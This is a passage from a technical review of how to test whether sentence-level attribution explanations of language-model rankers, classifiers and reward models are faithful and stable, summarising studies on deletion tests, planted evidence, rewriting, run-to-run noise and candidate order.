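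Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures test different claims rather than giving noisy readings of a single quantity, so better measurement would not necessarily make them agree. In their view, everyone agrees that a faithful explanation makes a correct claim about the model, but a list of numbers or a highlighted sentence doesn't specify that claim. "S3 is the reason" can mean that A's score depends on S3, which comprehensiveness tests, or that S3 is enough for the score, which sufficiency tests. In this case, the first claim is true and the second is false.

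Their framework breaks every measure into three choices:

1. which altered inputs to compare with the original,
2. what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour,
3. how to combine the results into one number.

They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Two test whether the attributions match the observed changes, three test whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the score, and three test whether the highlighted features can support the score or whether the score holds when the other features change. The framework covers only measures that query a fixed model, so it excludes tests that retrain the model without the highlighted features.

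Shanklin and colleagues justify choosing one measure over another by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. As an example, they cite lenders in the United States, which have to state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value, measured against the profile of an approved applicant.

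Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet fixing either of the unlisted factors would remove the full 4, which would help the applicant more than fixing either listed one. If the lender had recorded the credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

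S3 and S4 have the same structure, so this case seems to favour comprehensiveness or leave-one-out. But Shanklin and colleagues also give the reverse case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Fixing only one changes nothing, so neither factor gets credit under single deletions, as with S1 and S2. They conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason to question the Shapley ranking but doesn't show what should replace it. They are more confident that the comparison profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know what separated them from approval.

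For rankings, this suggests explaining the margin between a rejected applicant and the last person on the shortlist, not the first. It also suggests matching the test to the claim. An applicant asking which sentence's removal would lower their score most needs comprehensiveness. A recruiter asking whether one unverified sentence is enough to put an application on the shortlist needs sufficiency. An engineer predicting the effect of edits from the attributions needs low infidelity on edits of that kind. Evaluators should choose the test before seeing the results, because otherwise they can easily find one that the explanation passes.

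### Judging occlusion by more occlusion

All these measures remove text, as occlusion does, so no method can score higher than leave-one-out when the rationale is one sentence, as in ContextCite's single-deletion test. The test can also repeat the explanation's errors. For example, the mask that gave the filler sentence S5 an attribution of 0.5 would also give it a comprehensiveness of 0.5.

This circularity is harmless if the claim is only that deleting S3 would lower A's score by two points, because deleting S3 tests that directly. It becomes a problem when people take the result as evidence of something broader, such as what the ranker relied on when scoring the full text. A test of the broader claim should alter the text in a different way from the explanation, or use cases where the answer is known in advance.

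*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) rates input words in text generation by repeatedly replacing a random 30% of them with another language model's predictions and recording how far the probability of the next word changes. Its evaluation instead sets random entries of each word's vector to zero, more of them for highly rated words when testing comprehensiveness and fewer when testing sufficiency. Across three tasks and six language models, the method was more faithful than seven others. Both the method and its evaluation disturb the input, but they do so differently, so an artifact of word replacement is less likely to affect both.

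Their version of comprehensiveness also counts any rise in probability as zero. That would be a poor choice for rankers, because it matters whether deleting a sentence raises the score.

Occlusion isn't guaranteed to do well on a deletion test just because both remove words, either. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited typed decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list that the caller supplies. In one part of the audit, versions of an open model called Laya chose among five possible intents behind a short request. For 1,000 requests in Portuguese and 1,000 in English, the auditors deleted words in the order given by occlusion and then in a random order. Across four combinations of language and model version, the area under the deletion curve was 0.49 to 0.63 for the occlusion order and 0.68 to 0.79 for the random one. A smaller area means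 the curve fell faster, so occlusion was informative on average.

Decisions varied widely in how much they depended on a single word. In a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York, the word "horária" accounted for 0.995 of a probability of 0.997. In a request for notifications about calendar events, the model gave its choice a probability of 0.9999, and deleting any one word changed nothing. Brom and Weigang explain the second result by redundant evidence, the same problem that hides the licence in S1 and S2.

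The model's confidence also did not show which explanations to trust. Its correlation with the area under the curve ranged from −0.38 to +0.25 across the four combinations. If the same holds for rankers, a text's large lead over the next one in the ranking is no reason to trust its attribution.

Brom and Weigang then compared occlusion with other methods on 200 requests per language. They divided each request into at most eight pieces, so they could score every combination of pieces and rank every deletion order. Deleting pieces in the order given by exact Shapley values lowered the score faster than using occlusion's order in all six cases, by 5 to 23 percentile points. The gap was widest for Jev, a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Rounding made most occlusion values exactly zero, so the order depended on how the method broke ties, as it does for application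 A. Occlusion's order ranked between the 71st and 75th percentiles on average, and the Shapley order between the 94th and 96th.

The methods ranked similarly when the auditors replaced words with unrelated ones instead of deleting them, so the result is less likely to be a side effect of deletion. The auditors tested classifiers on words in short requests, but the explanation for the result applies to sentences too: an order based on single deletions gives little information about the effect of several deletions. For an application with up to eight sentences, or eight groups of them, it is feasible to score every subset (at most 256), which shows directly how good an order is.

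### A comparison with a sentence-based surrogate

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) compares occlusion with the paper's own method, ProtoSurE, which trains a simple classifier to imitate a language model's decisions instead of deleting parts of the model's input. The texts include film and hotel reviews. The classifier compares each sentence with a set of learned *prototypes*, each represented by a typical sentence from the training data. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. In the paper's example, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the "positive" score. The sentence contributions add up exactly to the classifier's score, but they describe the classifier, which gave the same answer as the language model 89.6% of the time.

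The main table covers three language models on four datasets, or twelve comparisons. These are the averages, and the number of comparisons in which ProtoSurE beat occlusion:

| Measure | ProtoSurE | Occlusion | ProtoSurE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.175 | 0.130 | 12 of 12 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.151 | 10 of 12 |
| Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.100 | 0.092 | 6 of 12 |

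(The paper prints 0.192 for ProtoSurE's average comprehensiveness, but the twelve entries average 0.175.)

The consistent advantage on comprehensiveness is impressive for a method that gets its explanations from a different model, but it doesn't show that ProtoSurE beats sentence occlusion. Wei and colleagues computed occlusion values for individual tokens and combined them into sentence scores. They didn't test deleting a whole sentence at once.

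In another test, with GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews, ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness was 0.005 and occlusion's was −0.018, so removing the sentences either method chose made almost no difference to the model's confidence. ProtoSurE ranked first, but neither method found sentences that the output depended on much. Rankings of methods should therefore always include effect sizes.

Someone could train a similar imitation of a ranker on the ranker's scores. The imitation would need to reproduce the order of closely matched texts, and 89.6% agreement on texts' categories is no evidence that it could.

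### A ranker that sees only the selected sentences

It is also possible to design a ranker so that part of its faithfulness needs no test. Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, proposed a design called Select-And-Rank, which works in three steps:

1. A small network, the selector, scores each sentence of a document for the query.
2. The system keeps the *k* highest-scoring sentences in their original order and discards the rest.
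3. A BERT ranker scores the document from the query and those sentences alone.

The selector and the ranker train together. Choosing the top *k* is all-or-nothing, which would normally block training, so during training the system uses a smooth approximation with some randomness. When ranking, it simply picks the top *k*.

Select-And-Rank discards sentences before BERT encodes anything, so the ranker receives no information from them. CLARITY selects after encoding, so it can't guarantee this. Given Select-And-Rank's selection, sufficiency is 0 by construction. The discarded sentences can still affect which ones the system selects, because they compete for the same *k* places and one of the two selectors that Leonhardt and colleagues built reads the whole document before scoring each sentence.

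With *k* set to 20, the design lost little retrieval quality. On a 2019 web-search benchmark, the version with the simpler selector scored an NDCG of 0.597 for the top 20, compared with 0.581 for an ordinary BERT ranker that read only the start of each document. On two other collections, it scored slightly lower than the BERT ranker, with 0.411 against 0.419 and 0.303 against 0.313.

But 20 sentences is a long explanation, and for application A it would be the entire text. A smaller *k* gives a more useful rationale, but below some point that depends on the length of the documents, the rankings get worse. Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker might use only some of the sentences it receives. Finding out which ones requires occlusion or another attribution method, which has the same problems as before but on a shorter text.

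In their version of that test, removing the sentences that the selector scored highest hurt retrieval more than removing random ones from the selected 20. This suggests that the selector's scores track what the ranker uses. However, the test measures the quality of the whole ranking rather than any one document's score, so it can't show whether a particular explanation is faithful.

In the study's human evaluation, eighty participants judged whether documents were relevant to a query, seeing either the full text or 5, 10 or 15 selected sentences. Their accuracy stayed about the same, and they worked faster with fewer sentences. Leonhardt and colleagues call this evidence of faithfulness, but it shows only that the selections are useful summaries, because people could judge relevance equally well from sentences that the ranker had ignored.

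The design's main practical benefit is that it makes some errors easy to locate. In one version of the system, the selector kept five sentences per document. For the claim "Commodore is ranked above a rear admiral", it kept the sentence with the answer from the article on commodores, which ranked 3rd. The article on rear admirals also contained the answer, but the selector dropped that sentence, and the article ranked 23rd. An engineer can see that the ranker never received the sentence and look for the fault in the selector. A reader who saw only the five selected sentences would not know that anything was missing.

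## Checking attributions against evidence planted in the text

Another way to test an attribution is to plant the decisive evidence. A practitioner can add a sentence about a nursing licence to an application that doesn't mention one, then see whether the attribution ranks that sentence first.

### Planted evidence and used evidence

The practitioner knows what they added, but not whether the ranker used it. If the ranker doesn't use nursing licences, an attribution of zero for the new sentence is correct. So the practitioner should first check how the edit changed the ranker's output.

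Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, included this check in a test of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral one. Then they measured whether the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction. It did for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions, so the model often didn't respond as intended even to obvious evidence.

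Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether attribution methods could pick out the sparse autoencoder features that each edit had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a changed feature above an unchanged one (random guessing gives 0.5). A method based on Shapley values reached 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. For sentences, additions are preferable for a simpler reason, since only text that is present can be given credit.

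It can be hard to tell whether a model used a text at all. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examines language models that cite a retrieved passage they may not have used. Attribution by passage, including leave-one-out, distinguished used passages from unused ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67. One likely reason is that a model can already know the answer, so removing the passage changes little. A planted fact is easier to test if nothing else in the text supplies it.

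### Mosaics of texts with known labels

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, avoid writing evidence by hand. They join existing texts from different classes into a *mosaic*:

1. Keep only texts that the classifier labels correctly, since it has probably found some evidence in those.
2. Pick a target class, such as negative reviews. Draw half the texts from it and half from other classes.
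3. Join them in random order, with a separator token between them.
4. Run the attribution method on the whole mosaic, with the target class as the output to explain.

Evidence for the target class should lie in the texts from that class, and evidence against it in the others. The score is the share of attribution that has the right sign in the right place:

TextFocus = (P_in + N_out) / (P_in + N_in + P_out + N_out)

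P and N are the total sizes of the positive and negative attributions; "in" means the target-class texts, and "out" means the rest. Each text's attributions are first averaged over its tokens so that long texts don't dominate. A perfect score is 1, and random attributions score about 0.5.

The study compared six methods on three versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Four of the methods, all based on gradients, scored close to 0.5 on every dataset. The other two were LIME and integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a neutral input to the real one:

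| Dataset | Texts per mosaic | Mosaics | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review excerpts) | 4 | 1,746 | 0.918 | 0.902 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 2 | 7,014 | 0.830 | 0.852 |
| Emotion (tweets, six emotions) | 4 | 1,202 | 0.943 | 0.845 |

Mariotti and colleagues call integrated gradients the best method overall, although LIME did better on full reviews. They didn't test leave-one-out. LIME was the only method they tested that deletes words, so its scores are the most relevant to occlusion.

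When the classifier was given random weights, the average score for integrated gradients on SST-2 fell from 0.91 to 0.51. The high scores therefore come from what the classifier learned, not from the layout of the mosaics.

A label is still only a rough guide to where the evidence is. A positive review can contain a criticism, and an attribution that correctly finds it loses points. The score also doesn't penalise an attribution for evidence it misses. If S1 to S4 of application A are the target texts and S5 is the other one, all of equal length, the leave-one-out values of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0 get a perfect 1, although they assign nothing to the licence.

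*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate text. It joins a passage from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, to one from SciQ, a set of science questions, and asks the model the SciQ question. The evidence is always in the second passage, so a method that favoured later text would do well. Randomising the order, as TextFocus does, prevents this.

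For a ranker, a mosaic could combine sentences from texts that rank near the top for a query with sentences from texts that rank near the bottom. But a high-ranking text contains plenty of filler, so someone would first have to check which of its sentences affect the score.

### Adding and removing qualifications in résumés

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, edited the evidence for single qualifications in résumés and measured how language models responded. They took 14 job descriptions from India and had GPT-5.6 write a résumé for each that met the requirements and nothing more. For each job, they chose three required qualifications to remove and three preferred ones to add. The original, every combination of removals and every combination of additions make 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés in total. Four open-weight models judged each version 20 times.

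The table shows the percentage of jobs in which a single edit moved the average result in the expected direction. The models either decided whether to shortlist the résumé or scored it from 0 to 100:

| Model | Removal, decision | Removal, score | Addition, decision | Addition, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 14% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 29% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 0% | 57% |
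| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 0% | 93% |

Scores clearly responded to more of the edits than decisions did, but part of the gap comes from how responses were counted. Any change in the average score counted, however small, so a score that varied only at random between calls would move in the expected direction about half the time. Nemotron's 57% for additions (8 of 14 jobs) is barely better than that. Additions also had little room to change a decision, because the original résumés already met every requirement.

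The effects of individual qualifications are more useful for testing attributions. For a backend engineer, removing the evidence of SQL and database work lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by an estimated 19.6 points and DeepSeek's by 3.9. Removing the evidence of automated testing, which the job also required, raised DeepSeek's score by 2.0. These are point estimates without margins of error, but if they are right, an attribution that gave the testing sentence a negative value would be faithful to DeepSeek, even though a recruiter would probably call it a mistake.

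When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time when it came first. Anyone planting evidence to test a ranker like this has to keep the order of the texts fixed, or test both orders, to avoid mistaking the effect of position for that of the evidence.

The audit measures how evidence affects a model's output. It doesn't test an attribution method, because Roy and colleagues never used one to find the edited passages. The edited résumés would suit such a test well, though, since the location of each edit and its effect on each model are known.

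### Rewriting answers to test reward models

Several studies test reward models by having a language model rewrite a chatbot's answer to change one quality. Rewriting leaves no gap in the text, but the rewriter tends to change other things too.

Suppose a version of the nurse ranker takes off 1 point for typos, and application A is full of them, so it scores 5. A language model removes the experience but also fixes the typos, which brings the score to 4. The drop is 1 point, although the experience is worth 2. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) solves this by rewriting twice. The language model puts the experience back into the first rewrite, producing a clean application that scores 6. The difference between the two rewrites is 6 − 4 = 2, the correct effect.

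To see why this works, let *w* be 1 if the text has the quality and 0 if not, and let ξ stand for everything the rewriter changes by accident. Suppose the score is the sum of two separate parts, *g*(*w*) + *h*(ξ), where *g* also includes whatever the rewriter leaves alone. For a text that starts with the quality:

- original: *g*(1) + *h*(ξ₀)
- first rewrite: *g*(0) + *h*(ξ₁)
- second rewrite: *g*(1) + *h*(ξ₂)

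The original minus the first rewrite is *g*(1) − *g*(0) + *h*(ξ₀) − *h*(ξ₁), which mixes the effect of the quality with the effect of the clean-up. The second rewrite minus the first is

*g*(1) − *g*(0) + *h*(ξ₂) − *h*(ξ₁)

If the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both rewrites, *h*(ξ₂) and *h*(ξ₁) have the same average and cancel, leaving *g*(1) − *g*(0).

The cancellation fails if the side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the language model also adds polish worth half a point whenever it adds experience, the second rewrite scores 6.5 and the estimate is 2.5. The cancellation also fails if the two parts of the score interact. Suppose experience counts for only half as much in a text with typos. Experience is then worth 1 point in the application as submitted, but the two clean rewrites still give an estimate of 2. Because the side effects cancel only on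 average, explaining a single application takes several pairs of rewrites.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by estimating how much starting with a vowel changes a review's score, which should be not at all. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. The single-rewrite estimate therefore suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is 0. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

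Some rewrites introduced errors that a second rewrite can't repair, so someone still has to read a sample of them. To make one review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite turned this into "My ex-girlfriend".

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) varies 15 qualities of answers one at a time, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each quality, GPT-4o makes the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better, and the reward model compares the new version with the other original answer. The share of comparisons in which the preference flips measures how sensitive the model is to that quality. On a dataset of questions about harmful activities, one of three reward models reacted most to qualities such as harmlessness and sensitivity. It was the only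 one trained on that dataset, which supports the method.

Whether a flip occurs depends on how far apart the two answers were to begin with, just as a change of position in a ranking depends on the initial gap between items. The method also rewrites only once, so the rewriter's side effects stay in the result.

The list of 15 qualities can't reveal a preference for a quality that isn't on it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a language model to propose reasons in its own words, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." A second model adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A reason passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Reasons that pass become examples of good explanations for further training.

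On 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19% to 23% for contrastive explanations. The training helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed.

The pass rule is also lenient because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. If irrelevant edits moved each score up or down at random, a quarter of them would pass both tests. He and colleagues don't report how often irrelevant edits pass, so it's hard to tell how far above chance the results are.

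They also do not rewrite twice. In one of their examples, the reason is that the answer refers to its source. The rewriter changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems", and the score rose from −1.8 to −0.6. The edit also corrected the singular to the plural, which may explain part of the gain.

All three methods test a quality of the whole answer. To test a single sentence, the rewriter has to keep the rest of the text unchanged, for example by changing only "six years" to "six weeks" in S3.

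### A planted-sentence test for a ranking

These studies suggest a test that a practitioner can run on their own ranker:

1. Choose texts that lack a fact the ranker is likely to reward, and write the fact as a sentence in several wordings.
2. Insert the sentence at a random position in each text. In a second copy, insert an irrelevant sentence of similar length at the same position.
3. Rank both copies against the same rivals. Keep the case only if the copy with the fact ranks higher, and record how many cases fail.
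4. Run the attribution method on the copy with the fact.
5. Count how often the planted sentence comes first.
6. Repeat with the fact stated twice, in different words and in different places.

The irrelevant sentence in step 2 is needed because extra text can raise a score by itself, as MacAvaney and colleagues found with monoBERT. If the ranker's scores vary between runs, step 3 needs repeated runs and a minimum difference fixed in advance. The failed cases are also worth reporting because they show what the ranker ignores.

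Suppose the original application contains only S3, S4 and S5. It scores 3 and ranks third, behind B at 5 and C at 3.5. Adding S1 raises it to 6 and first place, so the ranker uses the licence. Adding S2 as well produces application A, which still scores 6. The values below follow the order of the sentences:

| Procedure | Licence stated once (S1, S3, S4, S5) | Licence stated twice (S1 to S5) |
|---|---|---|
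| Leave-one-out | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| Each sentence alone | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley values | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0 |

All three procedures rank the planted sentence first when the licence appears once. When it appears twice, leave-one-out ranks both planted sentences level with the filler, because removing either one leaves the same information in the other. The check in step 3 has to compare the text with both sentences to the text with neither, since adding a second copy to the first changes nothing. Counting how often both planted sentences take the top two places is also useful, because a method that finds only one has missed half of the evidence.

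Planting a single sentence is too easy a test for leave-one-out with plain deletion. Deleting the planted sentence restores the original text, so the sentence's attribution always equals the effect of adding it. The planted sentence ranks first unless another sentence has a higher attribution. The test is harder for methods that mask text, fit a linear model or re-project a concept score. For re-projection, the practitioner should also confirm that the planted sentence raises the concept score.

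A faithful attribution may not rank the planted sentence first. If the planted fact adds 2 points to the score and another sentence adds 3, the planted sentence should come second. It is safest to plant a strong fact in a weak text, one that scores little more than an empty page.

The count in step 5 is the same as Hit@1 in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), which traces AI agents' actions to sentences. Hit@*k* is the share of cases in which at least one of the top *k* sentences is correct. There, a sentence is correct only if all five human annotators picked it, so Hit@*k* is closer to a measure of plausibility. Planting a sentence and confirming that the rank moves makes Hit@1 a test of faithfulness.

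Choosing a sentence at random from a text of *n* sentences would find the planted one in 1 of *n* cases. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the query is a tougher baseline. With 50 planted sentences, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so comparing two similar methods requires more cases. Both methods should get the same texts.

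## Testing whether an attribution is stable

An attribution method can find a planted sentence and then highlight a different one after someone fixes a typo or runs the ranker again. Five things can change between two attributions of the same text, and only some of the resulting differences are the method's fault:

| What changed | What a different attribution means |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the same procedure ran again | Noise, either in the method's sampling or in the ranker's scores |
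| The order of the candidates | The ranker's scores depend on the order |
| The wording, in a way that should not matter | Either the method is unreliable or the ranker now uses the text differently |
| The ranker | Usually a real difference between the two rankers |
| The concept dictionary (the learned set of concept directions) | A fault in the explanation, because the ranker is the same |

The third case is the hardest to judge. Suppose a typo makes the nurse ranker miss the licence in S1. S2 also states the licence, so application A still scores 6, but the leave-one-out values change from 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 to 0, 3, 2, 2, 0, and S2 becomes the top sentence. Both attributions are right, because the ranker now gets the licence only from S2. This case violates Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs with the same output.

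A practitioner can check this by deleting S2 from both versions and comparing the drops in score. Leave-one-out with plain deletion already includes this check. If the ranker always returns the same score for the same text, any change in the drops is a change in how the ranker responds to deletions. Methods that sample, mask or fit a model need the check as a separate step.

The simplest measure of stability is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the top sentence changes. It counts a swap between S3 and S4, which tie at 2 points, the same as a change to a filler sentence. The overlap between the top few sentences and the rank correlation between whole attributions are less sensitive to such swaps. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes measures that divide the change in an attribution by the change in the input, the internal representation or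 the output. Dividing by the change in output penalizes a change in attribution less when the score also changes. In the typo example, however, the score did not change, so this measure would be infinite even though the new attribution is correct.

(Some papers use the word differently. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if adding more features to it rarely changes the prediction, which is closer to sufficiency.)

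### Repeated runs and the size of the noise

A stability test should first check whether the ranker gives the same text the same score twice. Language models often don't, even with all deliberate randomness turned off, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order depends on what else is running.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions 50 times on small language models, alongside varying sets of other questions. About 90% of the word probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The raw scores behind probabilities near 0 or 1 varied just as much, but converting them to probabilities shrinks differences at both ends, so those probabilities hardly changed. A ranker that outputs probabilities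 near 1 can therefore look more repeatable than it is, so raw scores are a fairer test.

More precise arithmetic can make a model's results more repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across hardware settings when it used a common 16-bit format. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

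Small variations matter most near a threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the commercial model Jev marked one set of answers five times. In one setting, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. The language model Luna judged 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71.

To see what this means for an attribution, suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that deleting a sentence lowers A's score by 0.4 in a single comparison. Both scores are noisy, so the standard deviation of their difference is

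√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42

A drop of 0.4 is within the noise of one comparison. Averaging over 20 pairs of runs reduces the error to 0.42/√20, or about 0.095, so a drop of 0.4 is more than four times the error. At the usual 95% level, a single comparison can detect only drops above 0.83, while 20 pairs can detect drops above 0.19. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If an application has 20 sentences and none of them matter, on average one will still pass the 95% test by chance.

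Doing this for all 20 sentences takes 420 calls, with 20 runs of the full text and 20 of each deletion. The full-text score enters every attribution, so an error in it shifts all 20 values together and can make filler look helpful. Extra runs of the full text therefore reduce the overall error more than extra runs of any one deletion. With 90 runs of the full text and 20 of each deletion, the error falls to 0.074, compared with 0.088 if the same 490 calls were spread evenly. For *n* sentences, the full text should get about √*n* times as many runs as each deletion.

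Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends the same approach for benchmark scores, comparing models on the same questions and averaging repeated answers. Wang also separates the noise in repeated answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Only the noise in repeated answers matters when explaining one application. Both kinds matter when claiming that one attribution method beats another, and rerunning the same 20 applications does not reduce the noise due to which applications were chosen.

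Methods that sample at random add noise even when the ranker is deterministic. In text classification, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.16 for repeated Shapley estimates that used 25 to 200 samples. More samples reduce this noise. Texts usually have far fewer sentences than words, so sentence attributions should need fewer samples than word attributions. Comparing runs with two random seeds is an easy way to check whether the number of samples is sufficient.

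### The order of the candidates

Some language models score several candidates in one prompt and give each its own score. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, tested how much those scores depend on the order of the candidates. They put each set of candidates in ten random orders and compared the resulting rankings:

τ-PSI = (1 − average Kendall's tau between the rankings) / 2

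The measure is 0 if order makes no difference and 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. They also set a score threshold, as a search system might when choosing passages to keep, and measured the overlap between the sets kept under different orders. These are averages over 18 passage collections for versions of the language model Qwen3-4B:

| Version | NDCG, top 10 | τ-PSI | Overlap of kept sets |
|---|---|---|---|
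| Untrained | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.439 |
| Untrained, scores averaged over 10 orders | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.707 |
| Trained on labels from one order | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 |
| Trained on labels averaged over 10 orders | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.743 |
| Trained to be consistent across orders | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 |

The trained versions rank almost equally well, but their decisions depend on order to very different degrees. Training for the best version added a penalty on the variance of each candidate's score across orders.

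The problem was worse when the model compared answers to a request, as a reward model does. In 88% of cases, reordering the answers changed which pair of answers the untrained model would have picked as "chosen" and "rejected" training examples. With consistency training, this still happened in 66% of cases.

Frohmann and colleagues split a score into a part that doesn't depend on the order and a residual that does:

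f(x, π) = μ(x) + δ(x, π)

Here *x* is the query with its candidates, π is their order, and the residual δ averages zero over all orders. If *x′* is the same input with one sentence missing from A, the measured effect of that sentence is

[μ(x) − μ(x′)] + [δ(x, π) − δ(x′, π)]

Averaging over orders removes the effect of position from the comparison. If each version of a text is run only once, both runs have to use the same order. For example, if A gains 0.5 points from coming first, scoring the full text in first place and the text without S3 in last place makes S3 seem worth 2.5 points instead of 2. If a sentence helps in some orders and hurts in others, the report should include this, because it accurately describes how the ranker behaves.

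A practitioner should repeat the same order several times before attributing variation to the order. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) attributes about 25% of the variability in language models' relevance judgements to the order and choice of the other documents in the prompt, and the rest to randomness in generating the judgements. Repeatable results can still be incoherent. Of the three models in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Qwen varied least between runs but was the least consistent within a run.

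### Harmless edits

The largest test of leave-one-out under small edits comes from the business software company Workday. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, used six text classifiers. Two were encoders, which read a text in both directions, and four were decoders, which read from left to right. The procedure was:

1. Take 200 texts from each of three datasets.
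2. Find the top word by leave-one-out, using the probability of the predicted class.
3. Edit the text by swapping or deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, or translating it into German and back. Most edits changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the text.
4. Repeat step 2 on the edited text and count a flip if the top word has changed.

This gave 64,800 cases. The flip rates were:

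| Model | Parameters | Film review excerpts | News | Full film reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 (decoder) | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
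| Llama 3.1 (decoder) | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The top word changed, or flipped, in 47% of cases for encoders and 12.5% for decoders. Among the decoders, the flip rate was 44% lower for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7–8 billion ones. The type of edit mattered even more. Deleting words gave flip rates of 83.4% for encoders and 19.8% for decoders, and shuffling words gave 69.2% and 22.1%. For character edits, the decoders' rates were 72% to 74% lower than the encoders'. Synonyms and back-translation caused flips in only 2% to 3% of cases for either group.

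Zhang and colleagues recommend large decoders for audits, although explaining a decision with one takes 64 to 636 times as much compute as with BERT. There are several reasons to doubt that the decoders' explanations were really so much more stable.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of scale, because the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder.

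Deleting words can also delete the top word itself. In a long text, the three deletion levels remove any given word about 12% of the time on average, so even a perfectly stable attribution would have a flip rate of about 0.12. That is more than half of the decoders' rate of 0.198 but only a small part of the encoders' 0.834.

The published formula also compares the top word's position rather than the word. If the code does the same, deleting any earlier word counts as a flip. In a 200-word review whose top word is in the middle, a 5% deletion removes ten words, and at least one of them almost always comes earlier. The synonym results suggest that the code does use positions. Replacing up to 20% of the words should often replace the top word, yet only about 3% of cases counted as flips. (The back-translation results don't fit this so well, since rewriting a whole text should move many of its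 words.)

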